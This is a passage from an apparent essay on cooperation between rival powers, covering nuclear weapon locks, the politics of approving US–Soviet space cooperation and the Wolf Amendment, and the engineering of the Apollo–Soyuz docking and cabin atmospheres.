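The same choice is harder with nuclear weapons. People who want rivals to share AI safety research cite the permissive action link more than any other nuclear example. It is a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

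A nuclear weapon's electrical system sets it off by firing detonators in the high explosive that surrounds the nuclear material. The lock is a switch that keeps the arming circuits from working until the crew enters a code, so having the weapon is not enough to use it. A higher authority sends the code with the order to use the weapon. Entering the code closes the switch, and the crew can then arm and fire the weapon in the usual way. The locks of the early 1960s were electromechanical switches with short numerical codes. Later locks take longer codes and shut themselves down after a few wrong attempts, and some can disable the weapon.

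The lock guards against misuse by people, not accidents such as an aircraft fire, and American officials first worried about their own allies and soldiers. American nuclear weapons were at bases across Western Europe, some of them mounted on allied aircraft, and President Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements for controlling them were legal. Documents collected by the National Security Archive describe the two dangers that officials wanted to prevent as "an ally seizing a weapon" and "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Kennedy halted further deliveries to NATO countries until there were plans to fit the locks.

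On 6 June 1962 Kennedy decided to buy permissive links for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those in American hands. The order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), followed a memorandum from Jerome Wiesner, the science adviser whose panel had drawn up the list of space projects the year before.

### What Washington told Moscow

American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks on its nuclear weapons too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have hit the United States or its allies. They could also gain from Moscow knowing about the American locks, because Soviet leaders feared nuclear weapons in West German hands.

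In December 1962, about two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, gave a public speech at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He described US measures to prevent the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, including the new locks. By most accounts, officials expected Moscow to read the speech and hoped it would follow the example. Some accounts also mention private conversations between American and Soviet scientists, like those at the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons, but these talks are less well documented.

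The speech had a practical advantage over a negotiation because Soviet officials did not have to ask for anything, sign anything or admit that their controls had gaps. They could adopt the idea without saying so, which suited a government that hid its weaknesses as carefully as its strengths. The speech also created a small but real risk for the United States, because an enemy who knows that crews are waiting for a code has a reason to attack the means of sending it.

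The speech gave the concept of the locks and the reasons for them, but not enough for a listener to build one. Many recent retellings, especially in writing on AI, describe the United States as sharing "the technology", which suggests drawings or devices. The evidence that it shared more than was in the speech is thin, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricted what officials could tell any foreign country about the design of nuclear weapons. Giving Moscow the locks' design, unlike the concept, would also have weakened the locks on weapons in Europe, because a thief who knows exactly how a lock works has a better chance of getting past it.

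Soviet weapons later had coded locks. It is hard to tell how much this was due to American influence, because Soviet engineers could have thought of the idea themselves, and the Soviet Union also controlled its warheads by giving them to separate guards.

### Why help with warheads was harder

Preventing an accidental nuclear explosion requires knowledge of the warhead's design. American designers work to a standard called one-point safety. If something sets off the high explosive at a single point, as a fire or a bullet might, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. Whether a warhead meets the standard depends on its shape, the amount of nuclear material in it and the arrangement of the explosive.

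An adviser can therefore do little without knowing the other side's design. Sharing the methods for checking one-point safety is also a problem, because the calculations for an explosive that goes off incorrectly are similar to those for one that goes off as designed. A country that learned these methods could use them to make smaller warheads.

Sharing the lock designs also became riskier. In 1962 the United States could describe a permissive action link in a speech because it was then a fairly simple attachment. By the 1990s engineers were building the locks deep inside the weapon so that nobody could bypass them, and explaining how to do this meant explaining how the weapon was put together.

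In November 2007 David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* that the Clinton administration had rejected a Chinese request for nuclear warhead locks in the 1990s. Officials feared that the technology would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American ones worked. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests when it stopped testing in 1996, while the United States had carried out more than a thousand, so almost anything an American designer told the Chinese was likely to be more useful to them than what the Americans learned in return.

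Washington did work with China on less sensitive subjects. Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the two countries cooperated on nuclear science, power, and civil safety and security. He says China came late to these fields and was eager to learn from the United States, which led in all of them. In the 1990s, laboratories in the two countries worked together on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, which required no discussion of warheads. These contacts collapsed after a US House committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

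Work on guarding material resumed later, and in 2016 the two countries opened a training centre for it outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, although specialists from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

### Ding's explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tried to explain this uneven record in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), published in the *European Journal of International Relations*. He asked when a leading nuclear power will help others, including rivals, make their weapons safer and more secure. Earlier explanations had focused on politics, such as the fear that safer weapons would make a rival bolder, but Ding also looked at the technology. He used documents and interviews to compare American decisions about the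 Soviet Union in the early 1960s, Russia after the Cold War, China in the 1990s and Pakistan around the turn of the century.

He finds that how a government can share a technology depends on its complexity. A government can share a simple device as an idea, because the recipient's engineers can work out the rest. A complex device requires tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that specialists gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. To transfer that knowledge, scientists from both countries have to spend time together and talk in detail, which they will do only if they trust one another not to exploit what they hear.

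The Soviet and Russian cases make the best comparison because they involve the same weapons establishment. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union barely trusted each other, but the United States still shared the concept of the lock. In the 1990s American and Russian weapons scientists worked on harder problems under a December 1994 agreement on warhead safety and security. By then they had been visiting each other's laboratories for nearly three years, and both countries had declassified some warhead information to make the work possible.

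Other things had changed too. The Soviet Union had collapsed, Washington worried more about stolen Russian warheads than about a Russian attack, and Russia, after some 700 Soviet nuclear tests, had less to learn from American designers than China did. Ding's explanation fits the refusal to share with China, but an ordinary fear of technology transfer fits it just as well, and relations had been poor since the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. He has only four cases, all involving the same supplier, so he cannot fully separate the effects of complexity from those of politics. His argument is most useful for showing that, because tacit knowledge cannot be conveyed in a speech, officials may be unable to help even when they want to.

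Pakistan's case shows that the recipient has to trust the supplier too. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists might get hold of a Pakistani nuclear weapon, and considered offering the locks. Sanger and Broad reported that lawyers objected because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the United States from helping countries outside the recognised nuclear powers with their weapons. Some American officials also feared teaching Pakistan too much. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their arsenal. The United States gave Pakistan helicopters, night-vision goggles and detection equipment instead.

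## Winning approval at home

After negotiators had chosen a subject and decided what they could safely disclose, they still needed permission from people who would never meet the other side. In Washington, Congress could refuse funding and the White House could withdraw its support. In Moscow, the armed forces could object to almost anything involving rockets, and only the party leadership could overrule them.

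### Congress and the joint Moon landing

Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon expedition with the Soviet Union, in September 1963, unsettled the members of Congress who were funding Apollo. They had justified its cost as necessary to beat the Soviets, and a partnership removed that justification. Kennedy wrote to Albert Thomas, the Texas Democrat whose House subcommittee handled NASA's budget, that a strong national programme would allow the United States to cooperate safely.

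A month later Khrushchev seemed to drop out of the race. According to *Moon Race Withdrawal Worries Congressmen*, a newspaper report from that October, the Senate Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, thought Khrushchev had given Apollo's opponents a new argument. Olin Teague, a member of the House space committee, suspected a trick to make Americans drop their guard.

Congress responded in the law that funded NASA for fiscal year 1964. *Public Law 88-215* (1963) gave NASA $5.1 billion but barred it from spending any of the money on "participating in a manned lunar landing to be carried out jointly" with another country "without consent of the Congress". The clause still allowed NASA to continue the 1962 projects and to start any other exchange short of a joint landing.

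Lyndon Johnson signed the act on 19 December, four weeks after Kennedy's death. In his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Independent Offices Appropriation Act* (1963), Johnson said the clause would have "no practical effect" because there was no chance of a joint landing before the fiscal year ended. He still called it "undesirable in principle", saying that it reduced his flexibility in foreign relations and might lead other countries to doubt that the United States wanted to work with them.

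Congress repeated the clause almost word for word in *Public Law 88-507* (1964), in August 1965 and in *Public Law 89-555* (1966). It was gone by October 1968, when *Public Law 90-550* (1968) funded NASA without it. Neither country had tried to arrange a joint landing in the meantime, so nobody tested the clause. It may still have done some damage, because any Soviet official who read it could see that an American president might be unable to deliver what he had offered.

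### Johnson's small steps

On 12 November 1963 Kennedy ordered James Webb, NASA's administrator, to develop proposals for cooperating with the Soviet Union. Webb sent his report to Johnson on 31 January 1964. According to the *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, he advised the government to set more modest goals, recognise the serious limits on what it could do with Moscow, and make approaches at the highest level sparingly.

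Webb's proposed projects ranged from exchanging data that each country already had to planning future flights together. The two countries would have measured radiation and the density of micrometeoroids, tiny fast-moving grains of rock, between the Earth and the Moon. They would also have studied the lunar surface and looked for landing sites. This knowledge would have made crews from either country safer, and none of the projects needed the consent of Congress.

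Johnson took the cautious advice. He left cooperation to NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences and seldom raised it himself. This was safe at home, because Congress had nothing to vote on and critics had little to attack. But it also sent American proposals to an academy with no power to accept them, and Soviet officials rejected, ignored or sidestepped the larger ones. The *History* attributes this mostly to the harder line of Khrushchev's successors, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, and to the war in Vietnam. An appeal from Johnson himself might have fared no better.

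### Who could refuse in Moscow

The armed forces objected most strongly to cooperation, because they had missile secrets to protect. Khrushchev publicly cited disarmament as his reason for refusing, but in interviews and memoirs from the 1990s onwards, his son Sergei said that his father had turned Kennedy down in 1961 because working with Americans would have shown them how few intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had. By the autumn of 1963 it had more, and in Sergei's account his father had become more receptive.

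Sergei Khrushchev was well placed to know, since he lived close to his father and worked as an engineer in Vladimir Chelomey's design bureau. His account of 1961 also fits American satellite images from that year, which showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles in service, despite his father's boasts. His account of 1963 is much weaker because it depends on private conversations that he described more than thirty years later, he had a reputation to defend, and the Soviet government's public behaviour that autumn gives it little support.

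The Soviet design bureaus had their own reason to be cautious about a joint Moon landing. In 1963 Sergei Korolev was still seeking approval for a large rocket, and he could expect to gain little from a landing that might use an American one.

The Academy had its own doubts about a crewed landing. According to *The Partnership*, its president, Mstislav Keldysh, told the British astronomer Bernard Lovell in 1963 that the Academy believed robotic probes could answer the scientific questions about the Moon more cheaply and quickly than a crew. He suggested that scientists from several countries first agree on the reasons for sending people and list the tasks that only a person could do there. Lovell passed this on to NASA. But Keldysh was speaking for the Academy, and the government approved a crewed landing a year later.

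By 1970 the request to cooperate was coming from inside the Soviet arms industry. The minister who recommended talks with NASA that April ran the factories and design bureaus that would have to do the work. Docking also revealed less than a joint landing would have, because Soviet engineers had to explain their spacecraft but not the rocket that launched it.

Brezhnev made better relations with the West his own policy and announced it as a "peace programme" at the 1971 party congress. After that, a general who objected to the joint flight was opposing Brezhnev himself. Few records of the leaders' discussions have come to light, so it is hard to say who resisted or how much.

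### From the Moon landing to the summit

The mood in Washington shifted toward cooperation within days of the Moon landing in July 1969. On 22 July Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska introduced a resolution to make the American space programme international. Two days later Representative Hastings Keith of Massachusetts proposed exploring space jointly with other nations. Other members made similar speeches. In November Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin asked the Senate to have its Foreign Relations Committee study every possibility for international cooperation in space.

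These resolutions were not binding, but they showed NASA that it could now propose a joint project without losing the support of Congress. Many members thought the Soviet Union would rather cooperate than fall further behind in an expensive race. Some also wanted the United States to spend less on space, and sharing the work seemed like one way to do that.

When the Soviet Union showed interest in docking in 1970, some NASA staff expected it to gain a good deal from an open discussion of American systems. They recommended talks anyway, "regardless of the Soviet intentions", according to *The Partnership*. NASA was about to settle details of the Space Shuttle and a future space station, so it was a convenient time to agree on common docking gear.

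The White House approved as well. Before George Low, then NASA's acting administrator, went to Moscow in January 1971, President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told him he could make commitments as long as they were limited to space. Low returned quietly in April 1972 to make sure that the Soviets could carry out a joint flight before Nixon signed an agreement for one.

Nixon and Kosygin signed the 1972 space agreement during the first official visit by an American president to Moscow. It was one of four agreements on scientific cooperation that year, and the two governments had signed eleven by 1974. Space suited a summit because everyone would be able to see the result. In The Hill's *Another Cold War, another space race* (2023), the former State Department official Roger Cochetti argues that both governments wanted to show their allies, armed forces and publics that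 confrontation need not lead to war. The choice of a televised crewed flight over a quieter project supports his interpretation.

### What made the flight easier to approve

The docking project avoided most of the objections raised to Kennedy's offer. Its stated purpose was to let each country rescue the other's crews, and few politicians wanted to argue against that. But critics pointed out that the flight itself would give neither country a working rescue service, because Apollo was about to retire.

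The summit mattered more. The agreement took effect as soon as the two leaders signed it, so the Senate never had to vote on it. After that, any official in either capital who wanted to stop the flight had to persuade a leader to break a public promise.

Each country also paid for its own part, so Congress never had to vote money for the Soviet Union. The flight cost NASA $214.2 million, about six per cent of its research and development appropriation for fiscal year 1969. That figure excludes an Apollo spacecraft and a Saturn rocket left over from the Moon programme, together worth about $100 million. Critics still called the flight a "250 million dollar handshake". NASA itself wanted the flight because it would otherwise have had no crewed mission between Skylab and the Shuttle.

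### Proxmire and the CIA

Proxmire, who had asked for a study of cooperation in 1969, became the flight's most persistent opponent. He had leverage because he chaired the Senate subcommittee that handled NASA's budget. In August 1974 the crew of Soyuz 15 failed to dock with a space station and came home after two days. On 3 September Proxmire asked NASA for a complete safety review of Soyuz. Supporters had promoted the flight as a way to protect crews, but he warned against risking astronauts' lives "for the sake of some untangible diplomatic benefits of detente" (quoted in *The Partnership*).

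NASA could answer because its engineers already knew their Soviet counterparts. Glynn Lunney had asked Konstantin Bushuyev about Soyuz 15 the day after its launch, and Bushuyev told him that the crew were testing an automatic docking system that the joint flight would not use. On 11 September Thomas Stafford, the American commander, brought General Vladimir Shatalov, who was in charge of the cosmonauts, to a press conference in Houston and let reporters question him. In December two cosmonauts flew a nearly perfect rehearsal of the Soviet half of the mission.

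Proxmire tried again after another Soyuz failed during launch in April 1975, this time by asking the CIA to assess the safety of Soviet crewed spaceflight. His request led to Carl Duckett's testimony about running two missions at once. On 3 July, NASA administrator James Fletcher rejected the delay that Proxmire had asked for. On the eve of the joint mission's launch, Proxmire released CIA findings that Soyuz had failed in almost half its attempts to meet and dock with another craft, that Soviet crews and controllers were less well trained than American ones, and that a small fire was a moderate risk.

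Proxmire had been questioning the safety of Soyuz for ten months, so Stafford was unfair to think, as *The Partnership* reports, that he had never worried about aerospace safety before and was simply against spaceflight. The book calls Proxmire "ill informed", but NASA published it and was partly defending itself. Many of his facts about the Soviet programme were sound, but most of them showed that it was behind the American one, not that this flight was unsafe. By July he had also run out of time, because NASA had finished its readiness review and spent most of the money, and cancelling would have embarrassed two governments. His earlier letter probably did more good, because it pushed NASA to answer questions in public.

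### What the leaders gave, they could take back

In May 1977 NASA and the Soviet Academy agreed to study a joint flight of the Space Shuttle and a Salyut space station. The idea made technical sense because Salyut could stay in orbit for a long time and the Shuttle could carry people and heavy supplies to it. Planners assumed the first flight would be in 1981. But by 1978 the White House was asking whether the United States wanted the world to see it as Moscow's partner in another expensive spectacle. Officials gradually set the project aside. The *History* gives political reasons, chiefly the quarrel over human rights, and no technical ones.

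The main argument against seeking approval at the top is that leaders who allow cooperation as a sign of good relations will want to end it when relations go bad, however useful the work is. Supporters had praised Apollo–Soyuz as proof that détente was practical, and Brezhnev said that better relations had made the flight possible. Once détente was failing, the same reasoning counted against a second flight.

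Scientists who avoided summits did not get much further. Their quiet exchanges in the 1960s produced little, and a crewed flight still needed the consent of the party leadership in Moscow. The mistake may have been to put everything under one political agreement. The medical, weather and planetary groups of 1971 had started under an agreement between NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences and did not need a president's sponsorship. The 1972 agreement tied them to the docking flight and the summit, so they depended on the same goodwill. When Washington let the agreement lapse in 1982, the two sides disbanded the groups.

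### The Wolf Amendment

Congress now restricts NASA's dealings with China much more tightly than it ever restricted the agency's dealings with the Soviet Union. The 2011 Wolf Amendment is named after Frank Wolf, the Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget. It covers NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which also advises the president on AI. According to Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, neither may use its funds to "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" any bilateral programme or contract with China or a Chinese-owned company. NASA also may not use its funds to host official Chinese visitors at its facilities.

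Congress can pass a law authorising an activity that the ban would otherwise block. Without such a law, an agency must consult the FBI and then certify to the appropriations committees, 30 days ahead, that the activity carries no risk of passing on technology or information that matters to American security. It must also certify that it will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. The ban does not cover meetings and projects involving several countries.

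Payload, a space news outlet, says the amendment has completely stalled talks on cooperation between the two space agencies. This is true of joint missions but slightly overstated for safety, since NASA exchanged orbital data with China's space agency in 2021 to keep their Mars spacecraft from colliding.

Officials have also disagreed about what the ban covers. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that OSTP had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on talks with Chinese officials. The Justice Department had advised that Congress could not control the president's diplomacy in this way, an objection similar to Johnson's in 1963. In 2013 staff at a NASA centre in California turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference on distant planets. Wolf said the law did not require this, and NASA reversed the decision.

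At a debate in Washington in late 2025, Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies defended the amendment. He said that China does not value transparency as the Soviets did, that its military is closely tied to its space programme and leading universities, and that Chinese hacking would make even routine contact risky. The comparison with the Soviets is his weakest point, because Moscow was hardly transparent about its space programme and its military had at least as much control. The hacking, however, is a new danger, and China's industry is far better able than the Soviet Union's was to use what its engineers learn.

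Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council argued for repeal, saying that export controls already protect American technology and that companies such as Apple, Tesla and Nvidia do business in China anyway. But export controls would not stop a rival from learning American management methods, as critics of Apollo–Soyuz feared the Soviets would.

Hart's strongest point is that the amendment prevents the two countries from starting small, because even a minor project needs a major change of policy. The ban covers planning, so NASA would need clearance before it could find out whether there was anything worth approving. Thomas Paine first raised docking with Anatoly Blagonravov over dinner, before there was a project to present. A NASA administrator who did the same with a Chinese official today would risk breaking the law. CSIS's proposal for compatible American and Chinese docking systems, which is justified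 by astronaut safety as the 1970 talks were, faces the same obstacle.

Congress has to renew the amendment each time it passes NASA's funding legislation, and could end it by leaving it out, as it did with the 1963 clause. There is little sign that Congress will drop it. Payload reported that the leaders of the space committees in both houses have supported the amendment. *Stop letting China exploit NASA research*, a June 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, treats the ban as still in force and urges Congress to strengthen it.

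## Designing joint work: the Apollo–Soyuz flight

American and Soviet engineers had been designing a joint flight for nineteen months when Nixon and Kosygin approved it in May 1972. To keep the two programmes separate, the engineers used a clean interface, in which each side builds its own part and discloses only what the other needs to make the parts fit. Each country would build, launch and control its own spacecraft, but the engineers had to agree on how the two craft would find each other, dock and let their crews cross.

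NASA needed similar arrangements between its own centres. In September 1971, according to *The Partnership*, William Schneider, who ran the Skylab programme, suggested moving a Houston manager to NASA's Alabama centre "to insure a clean interface" between the two.

### From Salyut to Soyuz

In late October 1970 a small NASA delegation under Robert Gilruth met Soviet engineers in Moscow. In both countries, spacecraft docked by fitting a probe on one craft into a cone-shaped socket on the other, so two craft with probes could not join. Caldwell Johnson, a designer from Houston, described an alternative in which both craft would carry rings with projecting guides that meshed. Vladimir Syromyatnikov, the Soviet docking specialist, began working on his own version that month.

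Each team then had to find out what the other could not change. In Houston in June 1971, eight engineers communicated with sketches and gestures because only one of them spoke both languages. Valentin Bobkov showed the Americans that the docking gear could be no wider than 1.3 metres, since anything larger would not fit under the shroud that covered a Soviet spacecraft during launch. A new shroud would have needed new aerodynamic tests. The Americans gave up the wider tunnel they had wanted between the craft. They had needed to learn only one dimension of the Soviet launcher.

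The plan at that stage was for Apollo to dock with a Salyut space station. On 4 April 1972 Vladimir Kotelnikov, the acting president of the Soviet Academy, told George Low of NASA that this was impossible. Salyut had one docking port, which the cosmonauts' own Soyuz would occupy, and adding a second would take too much time and money. According to RussianSpaceWeb, a station with two ports existed only as a design. Kotelnikov offered a Soyuz instead and insisted that nothing else in the agreements would change.

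Low was astonished, but he asked Lunney, the American technical director, who had no objection, and Low accepted on the spot. The change even helped, because the two countries now had to coordinate two launches instead of three. Low could decide so quickly because the joint work concerned the part where the two craft would meet, and the Soviets could replace the spacecraft behind it without starting again.

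Low was more worried about management. Soviet officials had not answered NASA's proposals for regular telephone calls between Lunney and his counterpart, Bushuyev, and Low told Kotelnikov that a joint flight would be very difficult if this continued. He also warned that he would advise Nixon against the flight unless the two sides agreed on organisation, documents and a schedule. The negotiators quarrelled over wording for hours. Sometimes a passage they had settled in English seemed to be a different agreement when it was translated back from Russian.

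US and Soviet negotiators agreed on seventeen points. Each control centre would direct its own spacecraft and consult the other before making decisions about the joint part of the flight. In an emergency, the commander of each craft would decide what everyone aboard did, including visitors, following plans both sides had approved. Crews would learn enough of the other language to act on what they heard. The people who would run the flight had to join the working groups two years before it, so that they would know their counterparts before anything went wrong.

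The agreement that Nixon and Kosygin signed seven weeks later set the flight for 1975. *The Partnership* contrasts this with the arms control accord of the same summit, which had no such timetable, and argues that the deadline made it hard for either government to stall. That is persuasive for the flight itself, since a team that missed a date would have delayed the other team's hardware. But the deadline also made it harder to plan further cooperation. From October 1973 Bushuyev kept putting off talks about what the two countries might do next, saying he did not have enough people to plan that while preparing for the flight.

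### Working groups and drawings

By the middle of 1972, five joint working groups, separate from the scientific groups of 1971, were designing the flight. One planned the mission and the joint experiments. The other four handled guidance and control, the docking mechanism, communications, and life support and crew transfer. Each group had an American and a Soviet leader, and its members signed minutes at the end of every meeting, which bound both sides to what they had agreed.

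Johnson had concluded in December 1971 that letters and a meeting every few months would never produce a design. He saw two ways to speed up. The key designers could meet often and informally, with authority to decide on the spot, or each country could take sole charge of some of the parts that had to fit together. He thought only the first would work, because dividing up the parts would take as long as designing them. The clean interface let the engineers ignore most of each other's spacecraft, but where the craft touched, they had to work more closely than some teams within one country do.

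On 27 March 1972 four Soviet specialists arrived in Houston to do this. An American drew the capture ring and guides while Yevgeny Bobrov drew the latches at the same drafting table, and another American checked that the dimensions agreed. By 3 April they had finished four sheets of drawings. Bill Creasy, who led the American mechanical designers, joked that the sheets must violate both countries' drafting conventions, but each side could build from them, and five revisions made only small refinements to the basic work. The sheets became part of a numbered document that fixed the shapes and positions of the surfaces that would meet.

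Communication at a distance was harder. Early in 1972, Bushuyev and Houston began one telephone call by establishing who was on the line and who would read out the Soviet answers. In *Apollo-Soyuz Test Project Docking System*, Swan, an engineer at Rockwell, which built Apollo, treats language, distance and culture as problems for the engineers to solve alongside the hardware.

The groups could also miss facts that nobody had thought to ask about. In July 1972, during a discussion of which craft should launch first, the Americans learned almost by accident that the Soviets planned to have a second Soyuz and rocket ready in case the first failed. This affected the whole mission plan, but it would not have appeared in any interface document because it concerned neither the docking gear nor the radios.

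### A docking mechanism for either role

The engineers called the new docking mechanism androgynous because both halves had the same design and either craft could take the active role in docking. Any spacecraft with the mechanism could dock with any other, which would be useful in a rescue. The design also suited two rivals who did not want to argue about who would supply the passive half. Jenks (2021), in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace*, sees it as an attempt to bridge the Cold War divide by technical means.

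When Johnson arrived in Moscow in November 1971 with films of a working American model, he found that Syromyatnikov had accepted the principle but changed the details. Creasy's team had used four guides and hydraulic shock absorbers, but Syromyatnikov wanted three guides and electromechanical absorbers, which use gears and brakes instead of fluid.

Both sides were right about their own designs. The Americans used hydraulic absorbers, which are most likely to fail by leaking and then collapse on impact. They wanted eight, so that losing one would matter less. The Soviets used electromechanical absorbers, which are more likely to jam. They wanted only six, because each additional absorber could also jam, and their planned device for absorbing docking energy would not work with eight in any case.

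The teams started from the Soviet docking design, with three solid guides, because the Soviets had invested a good deal in their design and the Americans had invested little in theirs. The capture latches followed the American design. The stronger latches that held the craft together followed the Soviet one, which had already worked on Soyuz and Salyut. Each side could build its shock absorbers however it liked, as long as they absorbed the forces, so the Americans kept hydraulics and the Soviets kept gears. The Space Review describes the result as two different pieces of hardware that met a common standard.

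The mechanism ran around the edge of the tunnel and left the middle clear for the crew. The docking went as follows:

1. The active craft pushed out its capture ring, a light ring on six movable rods. The passive craft kept its own ring drawn in.
2. The three guides on each ring slid into the gaps between the guides on the other, which centred the two craft and turned them into line.
3. Latches caught and held the rings loosely together, and the shock absorbers took up the remaining motion.
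4. An electric winch on the active craft reeled in a cable and pulled the two craft together. Pins entered sockets to complete the alignment.
5. Heavy hooks closed around the edge and pressed the seals together, making an airtight joint.
6. To leave, the crew released the hooks, and springs pushed the craft apart.

Syromyatnikov wrote in *Docking System of Androgynous and Peripheral Type* that the new mechanism was more complex than its predecessors and brought technical problems. One appeared late, in the autumn of 1974, when Rockwell's analysts calculated that friction might lock the parts together before they were fully aligned. Robert White, the American leader of the docking group, was in Moscow and thought the company had assumed unrealistically severe conditions. He and Syromyatnikov went through the problem by telephone with Lunney in Houston. About seven months before the flight,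 the Americans changed the alignment pin and socket on their side. By then the two teams knew each other's hardware well enough to make the change without reopening the whole design.

### Two kinds of air

Apollo's crew breathed almost pure oxygen at 258 millimetres of mercury, about a third of sea-level pressure. A Soyuz crew normally breathed air at sea-level pressure, 760 millimetres, so the crews could not simply open a hatch between the two spacecraft.

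The danger was to the cosmonauts. Nitrogen from the air dissolves in the body's tissues in amounts that depend on its pressure. If the surrounding pressure drops too far and too fast, the nitrogen forms bubbles, which cause decompression sickness, or "the bends". A person can prevent it by breathing pure oxygen for hours beforehand, so that the nitrogen leaves through the lungs.

According to *The Partnership*, the most rational solution would have been to use identical air in both craft. But Apollo could not operate at a cabin pressure above 325 millimetres of mercury, and the Soviets would not allow more than 40 per cent oxygen in Soyuz because of the risk of fire. Air that met both limits would have given a crew about a fifth less oxygen than at sea level. Apollo also carried no nitrogen for its cabin. In October 1972, at the Soviets' suggestion, the life support group decided to lower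 the pressure in Soyuz to about 520 millimetres while the craft were docked.

The table assumes that the air contained only oxygen and nitrogen, and that Soyuz used the full 40 per cent of oxygen. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury.

| Cabin | Total pressure | Oxygen | Nitrogen | Nitrogen pressure divided by Apollo's cabin pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz, normal | 760 | 160 | 600 | 2.3 |
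| Soyuz, while docked | 520 | 208 | 312 | 1.2 |
| Apollo | 258 | 258 | about 0 | about 0 |

The last column matters because a body that has spent long enough in a cabin holds nitrogen at that cabin's nitrogen pressure. For Shuttle spacewalks, NASA later limited the nitrogen pressure in the slowest tissues to about 1.65 times the pressure around the astronaut, and assumed that those tissues lose half of their excess nitrogen every 360 minutes. The engineers of 1972 did not have these rules, so the rules give only a rough idea of the times involved.

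By this standard, a cosmonaut could safely enter Apollo with a tissue nitrogen pressure of up to 1.65 × 258, or about 426 millimetres. Someone who has been breathing sea-level air starts at 600. If the tissues lose half their nitrogen every 360 minutes on pure oxygen, then 600 × 0.5^(*t*/360) = 426, where *t* is the time in minutes, and the cosmonaut would have to breathe oxygen for about 178 minutes, or three hours. If they lose half every 240 minutes instead, the wait is about two hours. Because the crews went back and forth during a two-day visit, waits of that length would have taken up much of their time together.

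In the thinner air of the modified Soyuz, the nitrogen pressure in the cosmonauts' tissues would fall from 600 towards 312 millimetres without any special breathing. It would pass 426 after about eight hours and get close to 312 within a day or two. The cosmonauts could lose this nitrogen while they slept and worked in their own cabin, and Soyuz would reach orbit two days before the docking, which left enough time. The first step down in cabin pressure, from 760 to 520 millimetres, was safe without preparation, since 600 divided by 520 is less than 1.2.

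The result does not depend on the exact oxygen level. At 30 per cent oxygen, the ratio for a cosmonaut entering Apollo would still be only 1.4. But the Soviets could not keep the usual 21 per cent, because at a cabin pressure of 520 millimetres the crew would have had about as much oxygen as on a mountain 3,000 metres high.

Besides changing the air in Soyuz, Soviet engineers had to modify the chemical system that produced its oxygen and add an emergency supply to restore lost pressure, as NASA had suggested. The Americans realised only then, after two years of discussing docking, that the Soviets had never carried pressurised gas on their spacecraft. Soviet specialists also developed a fire-resistant cloth for the suits cosmonauts would wear in Apollo's oxygen atmosphere.

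The craft still had different atmospheres, so the Americans built a docking module to go between them, a cylinder about three metres long that weighed two tonnes. One end fitted Apollo's existing probe, and the other carried the new mechanism. The module worked as an airlock, with a hatch at each end and its own supply of oxygen and nitrogen. To visit Soyuz, two astronauts entered the module, closed the hatch behind them, added nitrogen until the pressure matched that in Soyuz, and opened the far hatch. To bring a cosmonaut back, they closed the far hatch, let the pressure fall to Apollo's level while the oxygen rose, and opened the near one.

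The design placed nearly all of the new equipment on the American side. Soyuz needed new docking gear and changes to its air supply and radios, and Apollo could stay almost unchanged.

### Safety reviews, tests and visits

A clean interface created a safety problem, because each crew would enter a spacecraft that its own engineers had not designed and could not fully inspect. To address this, the working groups had each side explain in writing how it had controlled the dangers its spacecraft posed to the other crew, such as fire, an unplanned engine firing or a loss of pressure.

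The explanations described what could fail and what would happen next. For instance, Soyuz would keep its thrusters off while the craft were joined, and Apollo would hold both steady. If a Soyuz thruster fired anyway, Apollo's could overpower it. A rapid loss of pressure in Soyuz might kill visiting astronauts, so the Soviets described the equipment that would detect a leak and the duplicate valves on lines that opened to space. An American reviewer could check that the reasoning covered each failure without seeing the drawings for every valve, but he still depended on the Soviets to describe the equipment truthfully.

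Both sides relied on tests for the parts that touched. The docking group tested a two-fifths-scale model, then full-size mechanisms. In January 1974 Soviet specialists took part in Houston tests of the docking module's air system. Engineers had connected a working mock-up to two pressure vessels, standing in for the tunnels of Apollo and Soyuz, and put it in a vacuum chamber.

NASA preferred to test spacecraft on the ground in elaborate facilities that imitated space, while the Soviets preferred to test them in flight without a crew. Johnson, who had worked with both, could not say which was better. The joint project did not require either side to change, and in 1974 the Soviets launched two uncrewed Soyuz of the new type under the name Kosmos, a name they used for many kinds of satellite.

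In December 1974 the Soviets launched Soyuz 16 with Anatoly Filipchenko and Nikolai Rukavishnikov aboard. The flight tested nearly everything on the Soviet side except the meeting with Apollo. The craft carried a ring that imitated Apollo's half of the docking mechanism, and the crew practised capturing it, pulling it in and locking it. They also lowered the cabin pressure and raised the oxygen level, as the 1975 crew would have to do.

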